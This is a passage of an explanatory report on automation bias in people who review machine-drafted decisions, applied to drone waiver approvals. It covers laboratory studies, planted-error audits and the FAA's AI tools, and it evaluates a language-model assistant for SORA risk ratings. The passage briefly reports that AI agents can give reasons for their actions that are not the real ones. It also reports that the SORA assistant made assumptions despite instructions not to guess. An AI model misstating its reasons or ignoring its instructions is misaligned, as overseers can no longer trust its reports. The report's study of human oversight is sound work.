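Many cases in approval pipelines resemble the missile one. An air traffic manager may have local knowledge that the software could not supply, such as the whereabouts of a crop-spraying aircraft, and a suggested approval could make the manager less likely to use it.

### When deferring to the machine is sensible

None of this means people should distrust machines in general. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99 per cent of the time, a person answers them correctly 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

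| Share of all cases | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 89.1% | 9.9% |
| Machine wrong | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The reviewer and the machine disagree in 10.8 per cent of cases (9.9 + 0.9), and the machine is right in about 92 per cent of those. A reviewer who always defers to the machine will be right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one who never defers. But a reviewer who always defers catches none of the machine's errors, so the organisation could remove that reviewer without changing any outcome.

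Investigating disagreements between the reviewer and the machine is better than settling them by rank. These cases include nine-tenths of the machine's errors, and the machine is wrong in more than 8 per cent of them, compared with 1 per cent of all cases. If the reviewer can look up a decisive fact, such as the height of a crane, the pair could approach 99.9 per cent accuracy. They would have to investigate 12 disagreements for every machine error they found, which is very little work for an aircraft design but a lot for a blocked driverless car.

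When there is no further fact to look up, the right choice depends on how much damage each kind of error would do. Suppose a machine would approve a drone flight and a reviewer would refuse it, and each is as accurate on acceptable flights as on unacceptable ones. If half of all applications are acceptable, the machine is right 11 times for each time it is wrong. The reviewer should still refuse if a wrongful approval does more than 11 times the damage of a wrongful refusal. In the river temperature study by Yu and colleagues, a missed hazard cost 33 times as much as a false alarm. At that ratio, the reviewer should refuse the flight.

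But if nine in ten applications are acceptable, the software is right 99 times for each time it is wrong, and the same reviewer with the same doubts should approve the flight. An office therefore can't adopt another's rule about when to trust the software without checking what sort of applications each one receives.

The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent, and showing the machine's answer first makes them less so. In the gauge experiment, students without the aid noticed 97 per cent of the six events that it failed to announce, while students with the aid noticed 59 per cent. Both groups faced the same events, so having the aid made students less independent of it and therefore less useful as a check. Missing information has a similar effect. If an applicant leaves the crane off the form, the software and the official may both approve the route, leaving no disagreement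 to investigate.

Following a machine is a sign of bias only when the person had reason to do otherwise, a condition that Jovchevski and colleagues include in their definition of automation bias. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if no contrary evidence is available. In the gauge experiment the contrary evidence was perfect, so sensible reliance cannot explain following a wrong instruction. Real evidence is seldom so clear, so an official's agreement with a machine usually doesn't show by itself whether the official was biased.

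### People who reject good advice

Some people make the opposite mistake and discount or override a machine's advice even though the machine does better than they do. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Dietvorst and others documented it in 2015 in people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake. An averse reviewer has a high wrongful override rate, which an office will miss if it counts only caught errors.

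Two military incidents show that people can die when operators accept a wrong machine suggestion or reject a correct one. In the 2003 Iraq war, US Army operators of the Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing Cummings (2004), say that the operators accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its answer under extreme stress. Incidents like these have many causes and get attention because they ended badly, so they don't show how often operators make either mistake.

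Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report an experiment that tested the same people for both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point tried to identify a military target in a written scenario. They then saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Because the cadets answered before seeing the advice, the experiment can distinguish those who abandoned a right answer for wrong advice from those who were wrong all along. It can also identify those who kept a wrong answer when the advice was right. If people follow the analyst as readily as the algorithm, the problem is deference to advice in general, and replacing the software with a colleague won't solve it.

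Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education. These people came from an earlier run of the same experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to bias, and their trust in the algorithm more closely matched its reliability.

The result is an encouraging sign that training helps, but it can't show that training was the cause. Cadets choose a military career, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The public survey also came first, and many people became more familiar with AI between the two surveys. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey for a tiny amount of course credit, a very different situation from that of an officer who has worked with one system for a year.

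### What makes people more likely to follow a wrong answer

Job experience doesn't reliably protect people from a machine's errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and others in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from software. Wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. Among the pilots that Mosier and colleagues tested, the more experienced ones were more prone to omission errors. This may be because pilots with thousands of uneventful hours have learned that a silent warning panel means nothing is wrong, which is nearly always true.

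A little experience with a technology may be worse than none. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites research in which people who knew nothing about a technology tended to fear and reject it, while people with slight familiarity became overconfident. Insiders can become overconfident too. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving software. It worked almost perfectly, so he stopped watching, and he wrote in an email that he had grown so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

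Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office replaces software that is wrong in 100 of every 10,000 decisions with software that is wrong in ten. The reviewers caught 80 per cent of the old errors, but they grow complacent and catch only 10 per cent of the new ones. Undetected errors still fall from 20 to nine, so the new software is an improvement. But the review has become nearly worthless because it catches one error instead of 80, and the office can no longer rely on it as its main safeguard.

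Researchers have traditionally blamed automation bias on divided attention, since pilots and the students in the gauge experiment had to do several things at once. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, includes workload and time limits among the factors that affect the bias. But Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks, including reading heart traces and cancer scans, so a lighter workload does not guarantee careful checking. If the workload is so heavy that a reviewer has no time to consult the evidence, the reviewer can hardly be said to have neglected it. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call the resulting errors automation bias, and responsibility for them lies mainly with whoever set the workload.

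Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis, and when it doesn't show users how confident it is in each case. A screen that displays "approve" for every application in the same typeface, whether the software is nearly certain or almost guessing, has both faults. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that current AI systems tend to make plausible errors rather than obvious ones. This may add to the problem, because a plausible error doesn't warn the user that something went wrong, as a garbled answer would.

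Whether a machine tends toward false alarms or misses may matter as well as how often it errs. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examined how an imperfect aid's error bias affected people's trust in it and dependence on it in a simulated drone collision avoidance task. A designer can set a collision alarm to sound at the slightest risk, which produces many false alarms, or only when a collision is likely, which produces more misses. People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore real ones, while people whose alarm rarely sounds may stop watching for hazards themselves.

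### From an hour in a laboratory to a week at a desk

None of these experiments followed people who reviewed applications for days at a time. The students in the gauge experiment worked for about an hour, the missile planners made two decisions each, and the cadets answered a short survey. An official reading a drone operator's application can take a break, consult a colleague and look up the regulations. The official also has professional knowledge and a reputation to protect, so he or she should, if anything, do better than the students in the gauge experiment.

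Other differences suggest that officials would miss more errors than the students did. The aid made an error every five or six minutes, often enough to remind the students that it could fail. FAA staff handle six or seven requests per working day on the manual route for drone flights. If software drafted those decisions and one draft in 100 was wrong, an official would see a wrong draft about once every three weeks. Going by Lyell and Coiera's finding, people tend to stop checking software that is wrong so rarely. An official who misses an error may also never find out, because most badly judged flights land safely.

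The evidence is also harder to reach in an office. Many of the students didn't check it even when it was on another part of the same screen. An official may have to open an attachment, compare it with a map and write to the applicant. Skitka and her colleagues argued in 2000 that the harder information is to obtain, the more the outcome depends on a person's attention and effort, and the less on any belief that computers are superior. Having a week to decide helps only if the official spends part of it checking the evidence, and an official with hundreds of other files waiting has good reason to accept a plausible draft and move on.

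Office workers who see a machine's answer first probably also miss errors that they would have noticed alone. This effect has appeared among students, pilots and radiologists, with and without time pressure. The catch rates are harder to generalise, because they range from nearly zero for the pilots with the false fire message, through 35 per cent for wrong instructions in the gauge experiment, to 59 per cent for events that the aid failed to announce. The break-even catch rate of about 12 per cent in the earlier worked example lies inside that range, so an agency with similar costs would have to test its own reviewers to learn whether they were worth having.

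## Experiments on getting reviewers to check the machine

Instead of removing reviewers who miss too many errors, an agency can change when they see the machine's answer, what they have to justify, who works beside them, or what they know about automation bias. Researchers have tested all of these remedies. A good test measures how a remedy affects both how often reviewers catch errors and how often they wrongly override the machine.

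### Deciding before the machine's answer appears

Temporarily hiding the machine's answer lets the reviewer form an independent view. Psychologists call this kind of interruption a *cognitive forcing function*. Doctors use others, such as checklists and compulsory pauses, to avoid settling on the first plausible diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three versions on people getting advice from software.

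The researchers showed photographs of meals to 199 paid online workers. For each meal, the participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a substitute. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75 per cent of the meals and suggested replacing a different one for the rest. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Some had to answer first and could then change their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some had to click a button to see it.

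| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, meals where it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The three delays together more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals it got wrong. An official who can only approve or refuse would probably gain less from a delay. Such an official corrects a wrong approval by rejecting it, whereas people in the meal task who rejected the AI's suggestion still had to find the right ingredient. If every rejection of a wrong suggestion counts as a catch, the catch rate rose from 36 to 52 per cent.

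Overall accuracy hardly changed. Estimates from rounded averages suggest that, when the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion at once were right about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 67 per cent for those who had to answer first, wait or click. The gap may be due to chance, but if it is real, the delays also made people overturn more correct suggestions.

The value of a delay would then depend on how often the machine is wrong. Under the placement rule, ignoring the reviewer's time, the delays in this experiment are worthwhile if an uncorrected error does at least 0.8 times as much damage as a wrongful override. If the machine were wrong in only 1% of cases and people behaved the same way, an error would have to do at least 26 times as much damage. That is below the ratio of 33 in the river temperature study, so a delay could still be worthwhile for flight permits.

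The experiment doesn't show which delay an office should choose. The three versions did not differ significantly, but only about 47 people saw each one, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. Waiting 30 seconds hardly matters when an official has a week to decide, but it may be too long for a remote assistant with a car blocking traffic. Answering first takes more work, because the official has to do the whole job before seeing the software's draft. An office could limit that extra work by requiring it for only a sample of cases.

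*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that people form their own judgement first when deciding whether to approve actions that could do serious or irreversible harm. It suggests recording how often they do this and how often they disagree with the machine. But it presents the benefit of this order as a hypothesis to test, and cites the meal experiment only as indirect support.

People also found the AI more complex to use when they had to answer first, wait or click. Those who trusted or liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an office that chose the screen design its staff preferred might get the one that led to the most missed errors. Among people who enjoy hard thinking, these designs raised the share who picked both the right ingredient to replace and the right substitute when the AI was wrong from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 per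 cent, which could be chance, although both groups got better at picking the ingredient to replace.

The AI in this experiment was simulated and made one simple kind of error. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studies such interruptions when an AI proposes a plan for a piece of writing, and warns that too much disruption can add mental effort and worsen performance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building pauses into AI agents at important points, but do not test the idea.

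### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are meant to help reviewers notice the machine's mistakes. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive person could see if the AI had overlooked the rice, for example. People who saw this list along with the suggestion still followed nearly two-thirds of the wrong suggestions.

Every group that got suggestions also got explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Buçinca and colleagues cite other research in which explanations generally improved people's overall accuracy but did not help them detect wrong advice. In some studies, the mere presence of an explanation made people trust the machine more.

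The evidence on confidence scores is also mixed. In one version of the meal task, people saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. This made no significant difference, contrary to what Parasuraman and Manzey's review would suggest, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a language model's fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. They also note that AI agents can give reasons for their actions that are not the real ones. An official reviewing a drone flight would probably learn more from facts that can be checked, such as the height of the tallest mast on the route and the date of the map that shows it, than from a paragraph arguing for approval.

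### A second person, a prompt and training

Skitka tested three remedies at once, using the same gauges and imperfect aid as in her earlier experiment. The 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Before starting, some students learned that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

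The partner and the prompt made no significant difference, but the lesson about errors reduced commission errors. Students who had learned about the errors obeyed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who had learned that they must check the aid and 3.84 for those who had learned only that they could. The difference between the last two groups was not reliable. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, perhaps because a silent aid, unlike a wrong instruction, gives a person nothing to check.

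The lesson is easy to give, but students who heard it still obeyed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. They also started work soon afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last for months in an office. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias resists training. Buçinca and colleagues report that, in medicine, interrupting doctors as they make a decision has improved diagnosis more than teaching them about bias has. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to be made aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is unlikely to fix it.

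Skitka's study of student pairs was a weak test of adding a second reviewer. Both students in a pair watched the same aid, and the one acting as co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Two officials who review a file separately might do better, but they would still tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two officials check a machine whose errors are half easy to spot and half hard. Each official misses 10 per cent of the easy errors and 90 per cent of the hard ones, or half overall. Both miss 1 per cent of the easy errors (0.1 × 0.1) and 81 per cent of the hard ones (0.9 × 0.9), so 41 per cent of all errors get past both, compared with 25 per cent if their misses were unrelated. Adding the second official doubles the labour but raises the catch rate only from 50 to 59 per cent.

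*Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a general formula for this effect, following work by Eckhardt and Lee on separately written programs. Applied to two reviewers, it is

*chance that both miss* = *m₁·m₂* + *covariance*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are their average miss rates, and the covariance measures how far they find the same cases hard. In the example it is 0.16, which added to 0.25 gives 0.41. A local air traffic controller, who knows things that aren't in the file, would therefore probably help more than another official with the same training.

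### Having to justify the decision

People who expect to defend a decision may look harder at the evidence. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins notes that accountability can reduce some biases and encourage more complex thinking, but that most of the research is about people dealing with other people, not machines.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on students in 2000. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. But Mosier and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable in a flight simulation had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable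 and to check.

The pilots may already have felt accountable, since their jobs depend on flying safely, so the experimenters' demand may have added little. Licensing officials are probably more like the pilots than the students in this respect. An office also has to decide what its staff will answer for. If it investigates only the approvals that go wrong, officials have good reason to refuse sound applications. They have good reason to accept the machine's drafts if the office counts only closed files.

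For most of these remedies, the only tests involving machine advice used students or online workers. Professional pilots took part in the accountability experiment and in a parallel NASA study of two-person crews, but the NASA study had no lone pilots for comparison. The largest body of evidence on professionals at work comes from airport baggage screening, where the remedy is to plant errors for screeners to find.

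### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airport screeners look for guns, knives and bombs, which hardly ever appear. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image and become less willing to report a target. An official who checks software that is seldom wrong faces a similar problem.

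Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without the planted weapon, since the bag may also contain a real one. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further. A screener who doesn't respond to a planted image in time gets a message saying they missed it, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

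*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) exam­ines four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images, which appeared in 2.9 per cent of bags. It compares the screeners' scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

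Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the real item in the covert tests. Earlier evidence was less clear. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff and others that found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

Planted images tend to be easier to find than real weapons. The screeners found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than they found among the planted images. In an earlier study, screeners at an international airport judged about a third of planted images unrealistic. A screener who finds 90 per cent of planted images may therefore find a smaller share of real weapons.

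These results show that planted images can measure performance, but not that they improve it. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners got better at finding weapons, or because they came to recognise the stored images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that planted targets with feedback helped people find rare targets in a laboratory. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that detection was no better with planted cases than with a second screener. Planting may still have helped, since a second screener may help too.

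Planting threat images can also cause errors. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing was planted in it. They recommend continuing the covert tests, which also cover hand searches.

### Planting flawed applications in a licensing office

A licensing office could plant applications from invented drone operators in an official's normal queue. In one, the attached map might show a mast higher than the planned flight altitude, while the software's draft recommends approval. The official would then decide whether to accept the draft.

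The office would have to make sure that an official who missed a planted flaw could not issue a real permission. It could keep the reference numbers of planted files on a locked list and have the program that issues permissions reject every number on it. The invented operator should also have no valid registration or working account, so that nobody could use a permission if the program failed. Once the official decides, the screen can show that the file was planted and close it. If the official tries to contact an air traffic facility before deciding, the screen should show this before the contact is made, so that controllers don't spend time on an imaginary flight.

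Altering a real application would be riskier than inventing one. The applicant would have to wait while someone restored the file and reviewed it properly, as screeners do with a bag after a planted image. A different official should make the final decision on the application, because the first might remember the altered version. Invented applications avoid these problems, but they take more work to make convincing.

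The office should also plant sound applications, some with drafts that correctly recommend approval and some with drafts that wrongly recommend refusal. It could use the correct drafts to measure how often officials overturn the machine without good reason. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms this way, because the airport's system inserted images of weapons but no complete images of harmless bags.

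An office would have far fewer planted test cases than an airport. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison. At that level, 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was luck. For decisions that affect an individual screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

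FAA staff on the manual route for drone flights each handle about 1,630 requests a year. If 2.9 per cent of an official's files were planted, the official would see about 47 a year. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Buser and colleagues found accurate for their data, gives the reliability of a different number of plants:

*r₂* = *k·r₁* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r₁*)

Here *r₁* is the original reliability and *k* is the new number of plants divided by the old. With *r₁* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.47, the reliability falls to 0.52. If officials differ as much as the screeners did, nearly half of the variation between their scores would be due to luck, making the scores a poor basis for disciplining anyone. But the whole staff of 26.5 would see about 1,250 plants a year, enough to estimate the office's average catch rate on planted flaws to within two or three percentage points.

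That average will mislead if the planted flaws are easier to spot than the machine's own errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's errors by the miss rate on independently planted ones. If an official misses 60 per cent of the machine's errors but only 20 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3 and the planted test overstates the official's performance. The office would need to audit real decisions to measure the miss rate on the machine's errors. It would also have to replace the planted flaws regularly. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year, and average scores still rose until the test distinguished less well between screeners.

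Planted errors may help partly by making people expect mistakes. In the first gauge experiment, students who thought more of the aid's instructions were wrong tended to obey fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Telling officials about the planted errors might bring some of this benefit to real files too, although it might also make them overturn more drafts that are correct.

### Checking the override rate

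An office can learn something about how well its reviewers catch errors, without planting any, by comparing how often they overturn the machine with how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a reviewer decides 10,000 requests and overturns the machine on 20 of them, while audits show that the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time, or on about 200. Even if all 20 overrides were justified, the reviewer caught only about a tenth of the errors.

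In the notation of the placement rule, the override rate *o* is

*o* = *p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

Since the last term can't be negative, the catch rate *d* can't exceed *o*/*p*, and any wrongful overrides bring it below that limit. If the reviewer wrongly overturned 0.1 per cent of the correct decisions, about ten of the 20 overrides would be mistakes and the catch rate would be about 5 per cent.

The auditors must examine the machine's original answers, without the reviewer's changes, and sample the same kinds of request that the reviewer saw. They also need a large enough sample. If they find ten errors in 500 decisions, the machine's true error rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 3.7 per cent, so the maximum catch rate would be between about 5 and 21 per cent. Even 21 per cent would be poor for a reviewer who is supposed to be the main safeguard.

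When the limit is this low, the office might do better to have the official examine a sample of cases thoroughly than sign every one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that auditing a sample would catch more errors if there are many cases and the machine works within limits set in advance, but does not test this.

A high override rate is harder to interpret. If the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of decisions, a reviewer who overturns 2 per cent may have caught every error. But a reviewer who overturned 2 per cent at random would catch only 2 per cent of the errors, and 98 per cent of the overrides would be wrong. To tell the two apart, the office has to check a sample of the overturned decisions.

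## Drone applications read by a language model before an official decides

Drone pilots in the United States can ask the FAA for a *waiver* of some Part 107 rules, such as the rule that they keep the drone in sight. LAANC can approve a flight near an airport by comparing the requested altitude with a map, but somebody has to judge a waiver application's argument that the flight will be safe. The FAA has begun to use artificial intelligence in this work, and Swiss researchers have tested a language model on the European equivalent.

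### What an applicant must show

The FAA has a list of questions, called Waiver Safety Explanation Guidelines, for each rule that a pilot can ask it to waive. The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* also tells applicants to describe where and how high the drone will fly, what keeps it inside that area, and how the crew will train and respond if something goes wrong. Firms that want to fly beyond the pilot's sight must show how they will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to the Government Accountability Office. The applicant bears the burden of proof, according to Purdue University's *(NEW) FAA Operational Waiver Process*.

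Many applicants don't provide enough information. Aviation Today (2018) reported that by August 2018 the FAA had approved only 16 per cent of the 11,345 applications it had reviewed that year. Nearly 8,000 of the refusals, more than four in five, were for incomplete information, and another 800 were for an insufficient safety case. Many applications were no more than two sentences long, according to the FAA's *Waiver Trend Analysis*, last updated in 2022.

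Other applications were longer but vague. Kevin Morris, an FAA safety inspector, advised applicants not to write that they would fly "below treetops", because trees differ in height. If an applicant promised only to put lights on the drone, the reviewer would not know what kind they were or how far away they were visible.

The 2018 approval rate is a poor guide to today's because more than half of that year's requests were for night flights, which a 2021 rule change allows without a waiver if the drone has anti-collision lights. Most applications still lack detail, according to Unmanned Aerial Online's *Why the FAA Rejects Part 107 Waiver Applications* (2026), but the article gives no figures.

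In 2020 the FAA still processed these requests by hand, according to a filing titled FAA's *DroneZone*. Another copy of that filing, the FAA's *Information Collection Request*, describes a new online form that, like tax software, would block applicants from submitting until they had supplied every required item. Such a form would detect a missing answer but accept a vague one, such as "below treetops" for height.

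A person had to notice vague answers in drone applications. The FAA's *sUAS Part 107 Waivers and Airspace Authorizations (DroneZone)* (2023) describes how an analyst claimed an application from a list and then granted it in full or in part, denied it, cancelled it, or asked for more information. The FAA now cancels an application if the applicant doesn't answer such a request within 30 days. The FAA's *Operations Over People (107.39(a)) Waiver Trend Analysis* describes applicants who got approval after a request for more information. Some had tested how badly their drone would injure a person it hit, and others had chosen a drone that already had such test results.

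### What the order and the notice require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14307, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", on 6 June 2025. According to Evans's trade-press opinion article *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*, the order gave the FAA 120 days to start deploying AI tools to help review Part 107 waiver applications and speed up the process. The deadline was therefore 4 October 2025.

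FAA staff already had rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images and other content. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (Notice N 1370.52) took effect in March 2025. Under the notice, people must review everything generative AI produces within the agency for "validity, accuracy and completeness". Staff must not cite AI output as direct evidence or authority for a decision. They may use only approved software, must discuss its use with their managers, and are responsible for what it produces.

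If an AI tool flags a drone's parachute as too small, an official who wants to refuse the waiver for that reason has to find the parachute's size and the drone's weight in the application and explain why the parachute is too small for that weight. The tool's finding is not sufficient grounds for refusal.

But the ban covers only what officials cite, so the AI's answer can still influence them. An official who accepts a wrong draft and then finds a regulation that seems to support it has made a commission error without citing the AI. The notice doesn't require officials to form a view before they see the AI's answer, or require the agency to measure how many errors officials catch.

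The notice had a cancellation date of 23 March 2026. The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), from the FAA's parent department, similarly requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate the results when staff use AI for a document that takes final action. The policy's header is dated 26 August 2026, but its effective date reads "JULY XX, 2026", so it is unclear when the requirement took effect.

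### What the FAA has deployed

The FAA's *Request and Manage a Part 107 Operational Waiver* describes one tool in some detail. The guide explains how to use the Aviation Safety Hub, the website that now takes waiver applications. An applicant can upload a concept of operations, a document describing the planned flights. Automated tools review its first 150 pages and draft answers to the safety questions. The applicant checks and edits the drafts before submitting them, and then someone from the FAA reviews the answers. The FAA doesn't say whether the tool is a language model, though drafting answers from a long document is a typical use for one.

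The applicant is therefore the first person to review this machine suggestion. The applicant knows the drone better than any official and can easily spot a wrong battery life, but wants the waiver and may be slow to correct a mistake that makes the flight look safer. Once the applicant submits the answers, they become the applicant's own statements, and the official may not know which sentences came from the software.

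The tool could also miss emergency procedures that a firm describes on page 160, and the draft answers would then leave them out unless the applicant added them. The FAA warns that it reviews only the excerpts from an operations manual "that were found to address" the safety questions. The FAA's older *Waiver Application Instructions* referred to excerpts "that you cite". It is unclear from the new wording who finds the excerpts. If software does, an official who reads only those excerpts will not see a passage that the software missed.

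The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) confirms that the agency is starting to use AI to process waivers faster and with less labour. It doesn't describe the software or its accuracy, or identify who checks the output.

Only trade-press accounts go beyond this. Evans describes two practices. In one, purpose-built tools compare an application with fixed criteria. In the other, inspectors type their own questions into approved AI tools to check an application against regulations and legal interpretations. Evans treats the notice as formal permission for the second practice, but the notice does not mention waivers. The account is plausible but unconfirmed, since the article cites no FAA document that describes inspectors working this way.

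### How SORA rates a drone flight

European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but don't need airliner-style certification. The applicant describes the operation and rates two dangers. The *ground risk class* reflects the chance that a drone out of control will hit someone, and the *air risk class* reflects the chance that it will collide with another aircraft. A table combines them into a level from 1 to 6, called the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL). At higher levels, the operator has to meet stricter safety objectives and provide stronger evidence.

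In *On SORA for High-Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations* (2023), Habibi, Rao and colleagues describe their application to fly research drones on a university campus near an airport in Luxembourg. The pilot would keep the drone in sight, and a 30-metre tether would attach it to a heavy weight on the ground.

The researchers planned to close the site with barricades, which gave the flight a ground risk class of 2. Under the same table, flying the same drone over a populated area that wasn't closed off would be class 5. Their medium-strength emergency response plan left the class at 2, which would have risen to 3 without a plan.

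The flight started in air risk class d, the highest of four, because the site was in controlled airspace near an airport. The researchers argued that their drone would stay below 30 metres while crewed aircraft had to stay above 150. For a ground risk class of 2, the table gives a SAIL of 6 in air risk class d, 4 in c, 2 in b and 1 in a, so the argument about the tether could move the flight from the strictest level to the least strict.

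The applicant works out the ratings, but the aviation authority decides whether to accept them and authorize the flight. In this case the researchers got their authorization. An official can check the arithmetic in a minute but needs more judgement to decide whether the tether will hold and whether the barricades will keep people out.

SORA deals with some missing information automatically. An applicant who offers no evidence of a safety measure gets no credit for it, and one with no emergency plan gets a worse rating. But the method can't correct for a danger that nobody has reported, so an applicant who fails to mention a footpath through the site may get a better rating than one who reports it.

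### A Swiss assistant that must not guess

Much of the work in SORA is finding the right passage or reading a value from a table, which seems suitable for software. Habibi and colleagues proposed automating most of the steps while leaving people to choose the safety measures. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) describe a prototype that uses a language model for some of this work. They built it at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences with support from the Swiss aviation authority.

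The assistant uses a language model that must base its answers only on passages retrieved from a fixed collection of official texts. The researchers divided the SORA rules and guidance into passages by hand and used another language model to turn the tables into prose. When a user asks a question, the system searches for passages with a similar meaning and for passages with matching words, then merges and ranks the results. It gives up to ten passages to gpt-oss-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, which writes an answer with references. The system stores the passages and the full prompt so that people can check them later.

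The assistant can also rate a planned flight from five fields that the user fills in: the drone's mass, its altitude, the airspace, the ground below, and whether the pilot can see the drone. It then gives the likely regulatory pathway, initial ratings of ground and air risk, and the depth of assessment the flight will need. This output is meant to help an official, who still makes the decision.

The researchers told the model not to guess, and to state what is missing if the passages don't support an answer. The assistant also "does not infer missing parameters" when it rates a flight, and the user is expected to fill in every field.

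To test the search, the researchers took five passages and wrote three questions about each. When a question used the official wording, the search always ranked the right passage first. When they reworded the question more freely, the right passage appeared in the top ten results only 75 per cent of the time. Even for the questions in official wording, the sources fully supported only half of the answers.

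They tested the ratings on five drone operations, ran each one ten times and took the most common answer.

| Rating | Same answer on repeated runs | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory pathway | 83.3% | 66.6% |
| Initial ground risk | 86.7% | 80.3% |
| Initial air risk | 96.7% | 80.3% |
| Depth of assessment | 100% | 100% |

These percentages are unreliable because they don't fit the tests the paper describes. With five questions of each kind, a score can be 60 or 80 per cent but not 75. With five operations, the most common answer can't be correct 66.6 per cent of the time. The tests were also very small, and a larger model might do better.

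If the figures are roughly right, repeating a question is a poor way to check the assistant's answer. The assistant gave the same air risk rating almost every time, but about one rating in five was wrong. Repeated runs can remove random errors, but a model that misreads a rule will probably misread it each time.

When the search found only part of the relevant text, the assistant tended to write plausible answers that left out conditions, exceptions or thresholds. It was sometimes too definite about borderline cases. Its ratings of a single flight could also be inconsistent, because it produced them separately, under different unstated assumptions. It also made assumptions when questions were ambiguous, despite instructions not to guess.

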